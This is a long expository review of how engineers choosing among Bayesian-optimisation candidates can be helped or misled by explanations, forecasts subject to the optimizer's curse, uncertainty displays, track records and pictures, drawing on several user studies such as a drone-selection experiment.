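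CoExBO, which Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Looping in the Human*, is closer to the engineer's situation. It learns an expert's preferences, proposes several candidates, and shows Shapley values beside them while the expert picks one. The expert compares candidates in pairs because, according to Adachi and colleagues, experts are better at telling materials apart than at naming the best one. The method did well in experiments on battery design with human participants. It is also guaranteed to behave like ordinary Bayesian optimisation in the long run, even if the user deliberately makes bad choices, but that guarantee offers little to a laboratory that can run only 20 batches.

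Both methods explain a candidate's score only in terms of its inputs. They can show the engineer that temperature raised the score, but not the candidate's trade-off between yield and cost, which may be what the engineer has to decide on.

### Comparing two candidates

Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert (2025), in *Comparative Explanations*, designed a method called MOLONE to cover outcomes as well. It needs two models. The performance model predicts a candidate's outcomes from its settings. The preference model, which learns from the person's earlier choices between pairs, predicts how much the person will like those outcomes. To compare two candidates, the program works as follows:

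1. Sample points in a small region around each candidate.
2. Use the performance model to predict the outcomes at every point.
3. Use the preference model to score those outcomes.
4. Near each candidate, measure how sensitive the predicted outcomes are to each setting, and how sensitive the preference score is to each outcome. These sensitivities are the importance scores.
5. Compare the two candidates' importance scores. Where the first candidate's score is higher, list that setting or outcome as a reason for choosing it. Where it is lower, list it as a reason against.
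6. Show the results in a grid with a row for each candidate, one column for reasons to choose it and another for reasons not to.

Here are made-up importance scores for two batches:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Feed rate | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Yield | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cost | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The grid would list temperature and yield as reasons for candidate 1, and feed rate and cost as reasons against it. For candidate 2 the lists would be swapped, so the second row would repeat the information in the first.

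These scores also probably aren't reasons at all. Miller's evidence bears on whether a diagnosis is right, but a sensitivity score doesn't show whether a candidate is good. A high score for temperature means a small change in temperature near candidate 1 would change the predicted outcomes a lot. An engineer whose heater drifts by a degree might count that against the candidate. A high score for cost means the preference score depends heavily on cost near candidate 2, not that candidate 2 is cheap.

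One of the printed examples shows how this could mislead. It compares candidates A and B on a standard test problem with five settings and four outcomes, where the aim is to maximise the total of the first three outcomes. The grid lists outcome 1 in favour of A, and outcomes 2, 3 and 4 in favour of B. Someone who counted the reasons for the first three outcomes would choose B, by two to one. But under the usual formula for this problem, those outcomes add up to about 1.82 for A and 0.43 for B, so A is the better choice.

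Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the method with simulated choosers. One that picked the candidate with the higher total importance on the relevant outcomes did about as well as one that made no mistakes. But it could add up the importance scores, and the grid doesn't show how large those scores are.

Five AI researchers then worked on the same test problem, each making ten choices between pairs without the grid and then ten with it. They reached an average value of 1.69 without the grid and 1.83 with it, the same as the simulated chooser that made no mistakes.

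Five participants are enough to detect a large, consistent effect, since all five would improve by luck only once in 32 times if neither the grid nor practice made a difference. But everyone used the grid second, after ten rounds of practice, so even if all five improved, we couldn't tell which was the cause. The researchers had also told participants which outcomes mattered and let them see the outcome values, so a display that added up the first three values would have given them the answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about the engineers who most need help with a trade-off, those who are still working out what they want.

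### Whether the explanation or the facts in it helped

A much larger study tested explanations of an optimiser's settings, though its participants adjusted one proposal instead of choosing from a set. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; but Explanations Do*, asked 213 people to soft-boil eggs in a simulated cooker with six settings, including the egg's mass, its starting temperature and the altitude. For each egg, the program recommended settings that were slightly wrong, and participants had up to five trials to correct them. After each trial they learned whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect.

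Each participant practised on a chicken egg, cooked three eggs without an explanation and then cooked three more with one. Depending on the group, the explanation was a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text. Participants cooked 185 of 639 eggs perfectly (29%) without explanations and 344 of 639 (54%) with them. They also needed fewer trials with explanations and rated the work as less mentally demanding.

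The format made no detectable difference to success. With 71 people in each group, a gap of 10 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed, so the formats may not be equally good. But they all gave much the same facts about which settings to change and roughly what values to try, so it would be unsurprising if any difference were small.

Those facts probably account for much of the improvement. For an ostrich egg, the text told participants to leave three settings alone and gave ranges for the others:

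| Setting | Range on the slider | Range in the explanation | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yolk-to-white ratio | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Egg temperature | 0 to 35°C | 32 to 34°C | 34°C |
| Yolk temperature | 60 to 90°C | 61 to 62°C | 62°C |

The ranges reduce the search space by a factor of about 3,000, but the text doesn't explain why they are good, so it works as a more precise recommendation. Participants knew where to look but still had to experiment, because the researchers made sure that the middle of each range was not the solution.

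Practice may have helped too, since the eggs with explanations always came last. The researchers varied the eggs so that nobody could reuse an earlier answer, but participants could still have learned how the cooker responded to each slider. A new study could separate these causes by having one group cook all six eggs without help, giving a second group the ranges as plain advice, and giving a third the ranges with reasons.

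Of the successes, 56% used only values inside the suggested ranges. Chakraborty and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance, but the explanations were always accurate, so participants had no bad advice to follow.

### Splitting one verdict into parts

A program can also give a separate verdict for each kind of evidence. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. A language model gave an overall verdict on each car. Half the participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on specifications such as mileage and age. Within each half, some people saw written explanations. The overall verdict was right for 75% of the cars, both when the two separate verdicts agreed and when they didn't.

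The researchers expected the separate verdicts to help most when they conflicted, by warning people to look harder. The results were different:

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Parts agree: accepts right advice | 71% | 80% |
| Parts agree: rejects wrong advice | 38% | 25% |
| Parts conflict: accepts right advice | 69% | 69% |
| Parts conflict: rejects wrong advice | 46% | 47% |

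When the parts agreed, people took this as confirmation and followed more advice, both good and bad, although agreement in this experiment carried no information about whether the overall verdict was right. Conflict between the parts had almost no effect. Written explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, mainly because people accepted more good advice; they did not significantly change how often people rejected bad advice. Even with both additions, participants were right 67% of the time, which is less than if they had accepted every verdict.

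This is discouraging for Miller's view, because conflicting verdicts with explanations resemble a list of reasons for and against. For example, the photographs might be given as a reason the price is justified, and the mileage as a reason the car is too expensive. The match is imperfect, though, because participants always had an overall verdict to fall back on, and its explanation deliberately left out the conflict. Participants also never learned which verdicts were right, so they couldn't find out whether a conflict was worth noticing. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, explaining why they do, and stating what this implies about the program's reliability.

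The two verdicts also came from the same language model, so they could share the same mistakes. A list of reasons for a fermentation recipe has the same weakness if its support for a slow feed, low nitrogen and a long run all comes from one lucky batch. The engineer would see three reasons in favour without knowing that they rest on the same evidence. Naming the past batches behind each reason would show this.

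## Whether forecasts and past results can be taken at face value

A batch with an unusually high yield by chance can also inflate a forecast. Suppose the surrogate model predicts yields of 76, 71, 70 and 67% for four fermentation recipes, and the engineer runs the first one. Part of its lead may be real, but a recipe is more likely to rank first if the model has overestimated it, so the engineer should probably expect less than 76%. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this as a general problem for anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest.

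### Why the top forecast is usually too high

The effect is easiest to calculate when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of s. Any single forecast is right on average, but the highest one is too high:

| Number of candidates | Average excess of the top forecast over the truth |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s |
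| 4 | 1.03s |
| 8 | 1.42s |
| 16 | 1.77s |

With two candidates, the forecasts differ by 1.13s on average, and the higher one is too high by half that on average. The overestimate grows with more candidates because there are more chances for a large error. If s is 5 percentage points, the top forecast is on average about 5 points too high among four candidates and almost 9 points too high among sixteen.

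The optimiser may have compared thousands of candidates before showing four, and the excess depends on all the candidates it compared. Similar recipes tend to have similar errors, which reduces the excess. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the figures in the table halve, but the shared error can still make all the forecasts too high or all of them too low.

The excess also shrinks when one option really is better. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values. Here the gaps and overestimates are in units of s:

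| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These overestimates are from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A simulation error in the original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1, which made the problem look much smaller.

Something similar happens in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects several examples. In a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money, which suggests that people don't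 allow enough for the number of competitors.

Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that someone can choose sensibly and still be too optimistic about the result. If all four yield forecasts are equally uncertain, the recipe at 76% is still the best choice, and the engineer only needs to avoid promising a customer 76%. But if some forecasts are much more uncertain than others, the recipe with the highest forecast may not be the best choice.

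### Correcting the forecasts

The usual correction is shrinkage, which moves each forecast towards a typical value and moves uncertain forecasts further. The typical value is the prior mean, the average that the engineer would expect before seeing any forecast:

corrected forecast = prior mean + w × (forecast − prior mean)

w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

Each variance is the square of a standard deviation. Suppose recipes for another product yield 90 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the engineer has forecasts for two new candidates, A and B:

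| Candidate | Forecast | Standard deviation of its error | w | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 100 ÷ (100 + 25) = 0.8 | 98 |
| B | 110 | 20 | 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.2 | 94 |

The correction reverses the order, putting A ahead of B. B now has less than a 4% chance of reaching its original forecast of 110. It still has about a one in three chance of beating A, because its true yield remains more uncertain. An optimiser might therefore reasonably test B to reduce that uncertainty. If both errors had been the same size, shrinkage would have lowered the forecasts without changing their order.

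Smith and Winkler call corrections of this kind "disciplined skepticism". They also suggest that the curse may be one reason decision-makers distrust the results of an analysis.

A Bayesian model already makes this correction if its assumptions match the real process. Its forecast is the average of the yields a recipe might have, given the past results. Choosing the recipe with the highest forecast adds no information, so it is no reason to lower that forecast. A Gaussian process shrinks its forecasts toward its starting guess where it has little data, and an engineer who shrank them again would make them too low.

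A mis-specified model gives no such protection. Suppose the model treats B's error as 5 when the error is really 20. It then sets w to 0.8, forecasts 106 grams for B (12 too high on average), and ranks B above A. A Gaussian process can make this mistake if its kernel assumes yields change more smoothly than they do, or if it underestimates the measurement noise. It can also shrink too much, as it may have done for candidate 1 in the bioprocess example.

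In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments and kept those whose estimated effect passed a significance test. The raw estimates from the selected experiments were too high. Bayesian estimates with the correct prior were right on average, however strict the test. But Mudd and colleagues warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially after selection. Their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment so that a poor prior does less damage.

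*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes three meanings of the winner's curse and recommends choosing a correction based on the decision-maker's aim and the likely size of the effects. An engineer who has to promise a yield needs an accurate forecast for the chosen recipe, while one who only wants the best recipe needs the recipes ranked correctly.

### Checking calibration on the chosen candidates

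A model is calibrated if its stated chances match how often things happen. For example, about 90% of its 90% intervals should contain the true value. A model can be calibrated across all candidates but not for the ones people choose. With four equally good candidates and independent errors, an uncorrected 90% interval around the top forecast contains the true value only 81% of the time, and with sixteen candidates, only 44%.

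A laboratory should therefore check the forecasts for the batches it actually ran. For each batch, the engineer can subtract the forecast from the result and divide by the forecast's standard deviation, including measurement noise. If the model is well calibrated, these numbers will average about 0, with a standard deviation of about 1. An average well below 0 means the forecasts are too high for the recipes people choose, and a standard deviation well above 1 means the forecasts' standard deviations are too small.

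### Ways of showing uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated forecast helps only if people can use it. Suppose the forecast yield is 71%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The screen could show this in several ways:

| Display | What the engineer would see |
|---|---|
| Error bar | A line from 66 to 76, if it covers one standard deviation each way |
| 95% interval | A line from about 61 to 81 |
| Density | A smooth hump, highest at 71 |
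| Quantile dot plot | A pile of 20 dots, each standing for a 5% chance, with two of them below 65 |
| Sampled outcomes | An animation of possible yields, one at a time |

An error bar needs a label, because the same line could stand for one standard deviation or for a 95% interval. A dot plot lets people count possible outcomes. If a yield below 65% would ruin an order, an engineer can count the dots below 65% and see that this would happen about two times in twenty.

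In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested such displays on 408 people, who decided when to arrive at a bus stop. Participants earned coins for time spent on other activities and at their destination, and lost coins for waiting at the stop. Each participant made 40 decisions with one kind of display and learned the outcome after each one.

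By the end, people who saw 50-dot plots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single predicted time. Their choices were also more consistent. People who saw cumulative plots, which showed the chance of still catching the bus at each arrival time, did nearly as well.

Text was less dependable. When it gave a time with an 85% chance that the bus would come then or later, people did little better than with no uncertainty information. When it used 60% or 99% instead, they did nearly as well as people with 20-dot plots. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that no single probability suits every situation, because the sensible risk depends on how much missing the bus matters. Similarly, a note that a recipe has about a 90% chance of yielding at least 65% is little help to an engineer who needs at least 70%.

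In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020), Kale, Kay and Hullman tested a decision closer to choosing between candidates. They showed 622 people the predicted scores of a fantasy sports team with and without a new player. Participants estimated how often the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay $1 million in game money for the player to improve their chance of winning a $3.17 million award. The chance of winning without the player was 50%, so paying made sense only if the player raised it above about 82%.

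| Display, without a line marking the mean | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Quantile dot plots | 8.6 percentage points |
| Densities | 12.4 |
| Sampled outcomes | 14.0 |
| 95% intervals | 14.8 |

The best display for estimating was not always the best for deciding. When the predictions varied little, people made the least biased decisions with plain densities or with dot plots that had the mean marked. When the predictions varied a lot, they made the least biased decisions with plain densities or plain intervals, but still paid too readily. On average, they were equally likely to pay or not when the chance of winning was about 72%, and marking the means made this bias about 2 points worse.

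Many participants seem to have looked mainly at how far apart the two predictions were. Of the 442 who described their strategy clearly enough to classify, 62% mentioned this distance but not each prediction's spread. This habit could easily mislead the engineer. If one recipe's forecast is 6 points above another's and both have a standard deviation of 3, the higher one has a 92% chance of being better (assuming independent errors). If both standard deviations are 12, the chance is 64%, even though the gap is still 6 points. When there are two or three candidates, the screen could print this chance.

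A standard deviation also leaves out doubts that the model can't measure, such as whether a sensor was working. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes three experiments on showing statistical uncertainty together with a rating of confidence in the forecast. Participants decided whether to turn off an electrical circuit to avoid a costly accident, and each shutdown reduced their bonus by two cents. The researchers drew 50% intervals because earlier research had found that these supported decisions best in this task. For the fermentation tank, written notes like those in Mercado and colleagues' two-plan experiment could serve the same purpose as the confidence rating.

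### How much a display could help at best

A score of 97% sounds excellent, but it means little without knowing how well people could do without looking. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, compare participants with an imaginary person who makes perfect use of the available information. They calculate two scores for this person:

- The baseline is the best score available without seeing the display.
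- The benchmark is the best score available with it.

The difference between the two is the most the display could add. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the decision whether to salt a car park. The overnight low always has an expected value of 5°C, but its standard deviation is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. The chance of frost is therefore 0.6, 4.8, 10.6 or 15.9%. Salting on a night without frost loses 10 points, and failing to salt before a frost loses 100.

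Without a display, the best policy is never to salt, which loses 7.96 points a night on average. With the uncertainty displayed, the best policy is to salt on the two more uncertain kinds of night, which loses 5.69. Displaying uncertainty can therefore save at most 2.27 points a night. Displaying only the expected low saves nothing, because it is the same every night. If participants earn a cent per point on top of a dollar per decision, perfect use of the display raises their pay from 92.0 to 94.3 cents per decision, which gives them little reason to study it.

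Wu and colleagues then applied the method to the bus experiment. Someone who always arrived at the same well-chosen time, without looking at any prediction, would have earned 92.1%, 90.1% and 96.4% of the best possible payoff in the three scenarios. In the first scenario, a score of 97% would therefore mean the display had led to about 62% of the possible improvement. In that scenario, perfect use of the display was worth only 6 cents over the whole experiment.

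Wu and colleagues' analysis also changed the ranking of the displays. The 60% text came first in two scenarios and the 85% text in the third, while the 50-dot plot came fourth twice and eighth once. Fernandes and colleagues had ranked the displays by the last decision, whereas Wu and colleagues used all 40 decisions and couldn't exactly reproduce the original payoffs, so it is unclear which display was best. Dot plots may be better after practice, and simple text for people new to the task.

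The method can also distinguish between people failing to take in the information and failing to use it. With most displays, participants' choices reflected well over half of the useful information about the bus. More of the loss came from turning this information into a good arrival time, which people with interval plots found hardest. Working out the consequences for them might solve that problem, but a clearer drawing wouldn't. The engineer, for example, could be shown the chance that each recipe will cover its costs, next to its forecast yield.

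In the fantasy sports experiment, perfect use of the display would have raised the average payoff from $1.57 million to $1.77 million of game money. Participants' decisions earned fairly close to the higher figure, but they would have decided worse if they had acted on their own estimates. They evidently understood more than they could express as a number, so testing only their estimates would have undervalued the displays.

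The benchmark can set an unrealistic standard. In the bus experiment, each predicted time matched exactly one set of chances, so the imaginary person could work out the full uncertainty from a single number, which no passenger could do. The benchmark is best used as an upper limit, which can show in advance that a display isn't worth building.

A laboratory can make a similar calculation for its own candidates. If four calibrated yield forecasts are 71, 70.5, 70 and 69.5%, a random pick yields 70.25% on average, so showing the forecasts can raise the next batch's expected yield by at most 0.75 points. If the forecasts are 76, 71, 66 and 61%, showing them can add up to 7.5 points. The gain will be smaller for an engineer who can already tell good recipes from bad. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measures the most that new information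 could add to what a person's decisions already reflect. A forecast may add little for someone who has studied the same past batches as the surrogate model, and much more for a newcomer.

### How people search when they can see earlier trials

People can use a history of past results well when the problem is simple. Borji and Itti (2013), in *Bayesian optimization explains human active search*, asked 23 students to find the highest point of a hidden curve. The students clicked anywhere along a horizontal line to learn the curve's height at that point, and all their earlier points stayed on the screen. Over 25 curves, they found the peak 74% of the time and used 12.8 clicks on average. They did worst on a curve with a single narrow spike, which they found only 26% of the time.

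In *Bayesian optimization explains human active search*, Borji and Itti conclude that the students outperformed 24 standard optimisation algorithms. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers doubted this. The claim holds if finding the peak and saving clicks count equally, but one algorithm found the peak more often than the students when allowed 30 or more tries. That algorithm would be the better choice if missing the best recipe were far worse than running extra batches.

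Among the algorithms, Bayesian optimisation with a Gaussian process came closest to the students' behaviour. In a later experiment with 19 new students, the first six or so clicks tended to fall where a Gaussian process's forecasts were uncertain, and later clicks moved towards its highest forecasts. Another group, who saw four points on each curve and had only two clicks, usually placed even the first click near the highest forecast. An engineer with two batches left may likewise have good reason to turn down a candidate that the optimiser has proposed mainly to gain information.

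Individuals vary more than these averages suggest. Sandholtz and colleagues (2021) had to extend the standard acquisition scores they first tried because many people's searches fit none of them. A display built for the average searcher may therefore suit some engineers badly.

Borji and Itti also asked students to guess the height of a curve between known points. On the most complicated curves, the guesses were slightly closer to a Gaussian process's forecasts than to the truth. If engineers fill gaps in a history the same way, their guesses will tend to repeat the surrogate's mistakes.

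Each of these curves depended on only one setting, so the whole history fitted on a single chart. Borji and Itti leave open whether the results extend to more settings, and with eight, nobody can see the shape of the yield surface.

### How a track record affects reliance

The history can also include the model's own record. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their answer. Some people read that the model had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95% of the time on earlier cases; others read nothing about its accuracy. After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of them, and then made 20 more.

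People switched to the model's answer more often when its stated accuracy was higher, but the effect was smaller after they had seen the model get 80% of cases right. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference. In a second experiment, the model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy still mattered to people who had seen the perfect record, but hardly mattered to those who had seen the 55% record.

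The response to the poor record makes sense if the stated accuracy was high. A model that is right 95% of the time has less than a one in a million chance of getting only 11 of 20 cases right. The response to the perfect record is harder to justify, because a model that is right 60% of the time would get 20 in a row only about once in 27,000 attempts. People might still have had reason for some doubt if they thought the first 20 cases were easy.

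A record of 80% is much less decisive, because 16 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 58% to 92%. The researchers had calculated the stated accuracies from 500 earlier cases. If the new cases are like the old ones, a model that got 450 of 500 right and then 16 of 20 has been right 89.6% of the time overall, so the new record should barely change anyone's estimate of its accuracy. If the new cases are different, the 20 recent results may be the better guide, though still a rough one.

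People also seem to compare the model's record with their own. They generally trusted it more after learning that it had outperformed them, unless its record was far below its stated accuracy. Comparing the two records is sensible, but when each covers only 20 cases, a small lead could easily be luck.

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same task but also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Higher confidence made people think a prediction was more likely to be right, but it had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected whether they followed its predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people relied too much on accuracy observed over so few cases. They also note that a model's raw confidence scores may be poorly calibrated, so ignoring them isn't always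 a mistake.

### When a record corrects a forecast

A record is most useful when it compares earlier forecasts with results for recipes that people chose in the same way. Suppose the last ten batches yielded 6 points less than forecast on average, and the individual gaps had a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average gap is about 1.6 points, so the model is clearly too optimistic, and an engineer who sees a new forecast of 76% should expect about 70%. With three batches and the same average and standard deviation, the 95% range for the average gap would extend about 12 points either way, so the model might not be biased.

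Comparing forecasts with results also helps people learn to read the display. With the best displays, participants in the bus experiment improved by about 5 percentage points over 40 decisions. At two weeks a batch, an engineer would need more than a year and a half to make 40 decisions, so practice on past or simulated batches would be much faster.

Even a long record can mislead if it is selected. If the screen lists only the highest-yielding past batches, their results are probably too high for the same reason that the top forecast is. Suppose a laboratory has run 16 equally good recipes, and random variation between batches has a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best result will be about 5 points above that recipe's true yield. An engineer who treats that result as the yield to beat may reject a new recipe that is better. Running the top-scoring recipe again would give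 a fairer comparison, but it would occupy the tank for another two weeks.

The laboratory also has to save each forecast before it runs the batch. After every result, the optimiser refits the surrogate model, which usually brings its predictions for past batches closer to the actual results. A screen that compares these new predictions with those results will make the model look much more accurate than it was when the engineer had to choose.

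## Whether pictures of the candidates help or mislead

Pictures can reveal problems that a table of forecasts leaves out, because the table covers only the quantities the model predicts. For example, an engineer looking at a drawing of a car part may notice that nobody could reach one of the bolts. But pictures may also lead people to prefer a design because it resembles ones they already know, and an optimiser's best proposal may look unfamiliar. A fermentation recipe has no appearance of its own, but a chart of its settings over time, like those in the pigment task, can also look familiar or strange.

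### Choosing among drones

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, tested this with 29 student drone hobbyists and 127 engineering students. Participants picked the best drone from sets of 2, 8 and 16 for three jobs. A generative AI system had designed the drones from off-the-shelf parts, and a simulator had estimated their performance. In one job, a fire department needed a drone to monitor wildfires that could carry at least 10 kg, hover for a long time, climb fast and stay steady in a cross-wind.

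Participants chose from each set three times: with 3D renderings, with performance data, and with both. The data came as a table and a radar chart, and included hover time, maximum lift and cost. The figures below are the shares who picked the drone that the researchers scored as best:

| | Picture only | Data only | Both | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 drones, students | 10% | 98% | 66% | 50% |
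| 2 drones, hobbyists | 14% | 93% | 59% | 50% |
| 8 drones, students | 1% | 47% | 34% | 13% |
| 8 drones, hobbyists | 3% | 45% | 17% | 13% |
| 16 drones, students | 1% | 43% | 27% | 6% |
| 16 drones, hobbyists | 0% | 34% | 17% | 6% |

In every row, people chose most accurately with data alone and least accurately with pictures alone. Xu and colleagues express the gap between data alone and data with pictures as Cohen's d, which here is the average change per person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. Among students it was 0.63 with two drones and 0.30 with either eight or sixteen. Among hobbyists it was 0.71 with two, 0.52 with eight and 0.37 with sixteen, though the last was not statistically significant.

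The published test results also imply that a few students did better with the picture, but many more did worse. With two drones, 42 students chose the best one from the data alone but not when they also had the picture, and 2 did the reverse. The numbers were 22 and 5 with eight drones, and 31 and 10 with sixteen.

### The move to conventional designs

Xu and colleagues call a drone conventional if its propellers are symmetrical around the body and level with it. Students chose conventional drones much more often when they could see them:

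| | Picture only | Data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 drones | 90% | 2% | 34% |
| 8 drones | 80% | 34% | 41% |
| 16 drones | 87% | 11% | 39% |

Students who saw both pictures and performance figures still used the figures. Among students who saw only pictures of the sixteen drones, 32% chose a plain four-propeller model, more than chose any other. Only 6% chose it when they also had its performance figures. Many participants seem to have ruled out the odd-looking drones and then chosen the one with the best numbers among the rest. One student chose the drone with the best statistics "among the designs that look reasonable", and said of a better performer, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". Another student, however, thought a strange-looking drone's unusual design might be the reason it had better figures on every measure.

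This preference is only partly for symmetry, although the researchers describe it that way. The best drones in the sets of two and sixteen are symmetrical, but count as unconventional because their propellers are not level with the body. Among the sixteen drones, adding pictures to the data reduced the share of students choosing an asymmetrical drone from 37% to 26%. The share choosing any unconventional drone fell much further, from 89% to 61%.

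In all three sets, the best drone looked unusual, which explains why people who had only pictures did worse than guessing. Seeing the pictures was bound to make anyone who prefers ordinary-looking designs less accurate. If the best drone had looked ordinary, the same preference would have raised accuracy, so the experiment shows the effect of pictures when the best candidate looks odd, but not their average effect.

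Four aerospace professionals also took part. With data alone, all four found the best of two drones, three found the best of eight, and one found the best of sixteen. With pictures added, the numbers fell to one, zero and zero, and all four picked the same conventional six-propeller drone from the set of sixteen. Four people are too few for a firm conclusion, but they knew the most about aircraft of all the participants, and their choices still changed a lot. They may have had the strongest habits, or they may have seen a real problem with the drones they rejected.

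### What counted as the best drone

The researchers scored the drones with a standard method that favors candidates close to an imaginary ideal and far from an imaginary worst. They gave equal weight to hover time, maximum thrust, effective lift (the load a drone can carry besides itself) and cost. Two of these measures concern lift, so lift received half the total weighting, although the fire department had asked in its brief for more carrying capacity only if it didn't reduce hover time. Participants never saw the thrust figures.

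The table compares the best-scoring drone in each set with the conventional drone that most students chose instead when they had both formats:

| Set | Drone | Hover time | Maximum lift | Cost | Chosen with data | Chosen with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Best | 429 s | 50 kg | $657 | 98% | 66% |
| 2 | Conventional | 212 s | 27 kg | $845 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | Best | 307 s | 45 kg | $995 | 47% | 34% |
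| 8 | Conventional | 309 s | 11 kg | $623 | 25% | 30% |
| 16 | Best | 238 s | 241 kg | $1,584 | 43% | 27% |
| 16 | Conventional | 194 s | 154 kg | $806 | 9% | 31% |

In the two larger sets, no other drone dominates the conventional one. Someone who cared more about money than about lift could sensibly choose it, and would be wrong only by the researchers' weights. (If the job required 10 kg of equipment, however, the conventional drone in the set of eight would fail, because its 11 kg of lift has to include its own weight of nearly 4 kg.)

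This defence doesn't apply to the set of two, where one drone is better on all four measures and so ranks first under any weighting. A third of the students still chose the other drone, even with the data in front of them. This is the study's strongest evidence that pictures change choices in ways the data don't justify.

With data alone, people were also most accurate when choosing from the set of two. The three sets differed in their drones and jobs as well as in size, so this result doesn't establish that people choose better from fewer candidates.

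### The order of the formats and the entropy figures

Xu and colleagues tried two orders for the three jobs and found no significant difference. They don't report varying the order of the formats, and they follow participants' choices from the picture to the data to both together, so everyone probably saw the formats in that order. If so, participants were judging the same drones for the third time when they saw both formats together. Seeing the picture again may have made them think it should affect their choice, and some may have been tired.

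Some students may also have gone back to their first answer. In the set of two drones, at least 29 of the 42 students who dropped the best one had chosen the other from the picture alone. Practice is less likely to explain the fall, since it would normally raise later scores. A better experiment would give each format to a different group of people.

It would also repeat some questions without changing the display. In an early round of the study in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, chemists at the drug company Novartis compared 220 pairs of molecules. Twenty of the pairs were repeats, shown in random order and position on the screen, to check whether the chemists agreed with themselves. Random changes of mind would roughly cancel out, so they can't explain why overall accuracy fell in the drone study. But repeats would show how many of the individual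 switches were related to the picture.

The drone study includes one calculation meant to show that participants weren't choosing at random. It uses entropy, a measure of how widely a group's choices are spread:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of people who chose a particular drone, and the sum covers every drone in the set. Entropy is zero if everyone agrees and highest if every drone is equally popular. The formula uses natural logarithms, so the maximum for two drones is ln 2, or 0.69. The researchers compare their results with a maximum of 1, which would be correct only for base-2 logarithms.

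With both formats, the entropy for two drones was 0.68 among hobbyists and 0.64 among students. These values are close to the maximum, which should be 0.69 instead of 1, because the choices were split almost evenly. The maximums for eight and sixteen drones should likewise be 2.08 and 2.77 instead of 3 and 4.

The group may have split evenly because some people trusted the data and others trusted the picture, not because each person guessed. Entropy can also be low when most people make the same bad choice. With pictures alone, the students' entropy for two drones was only 0.33, because nine out of ten chose the worse drone.

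### Bias or missing knowledge

One explanation for these results is that people mistake familiarity for quality. A preference for the ordinary also appears outside engineering. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which they liked most. The posters were hand-made stand-ins for AI output and ranged from sparse to busy. When a set covered the full range, people chose one of the two middle posters 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

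When all eight posters were similar, the figure was 34%. Chen and Jiao conclude that variety pushes people towards the middle, but the similar sets contained four posters from the middle of the range, and only two of them counted in the measure. The comparison with chance in the varied sets is sounder, but people may have chosen the middle posters there because moderately busy posters are nicer. This experiment therefore also can't distinguish a bias towards the middle from good judgement.

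The other explanation is that participants saw problems the simulator had missed. The instructions told them to look for such problems, including outside factors the AI might not have accounted for. The fire department wanted a drone that was steady in a cross-wind, and the data had no column for that. Some students said that symmetrical drones would be easier to manufacture, or that asymmetrical drones would need specialised parts and cost more to maintain. These are reasonable concerns, and a participant who acted on them was following the instructions but could still lose marks.

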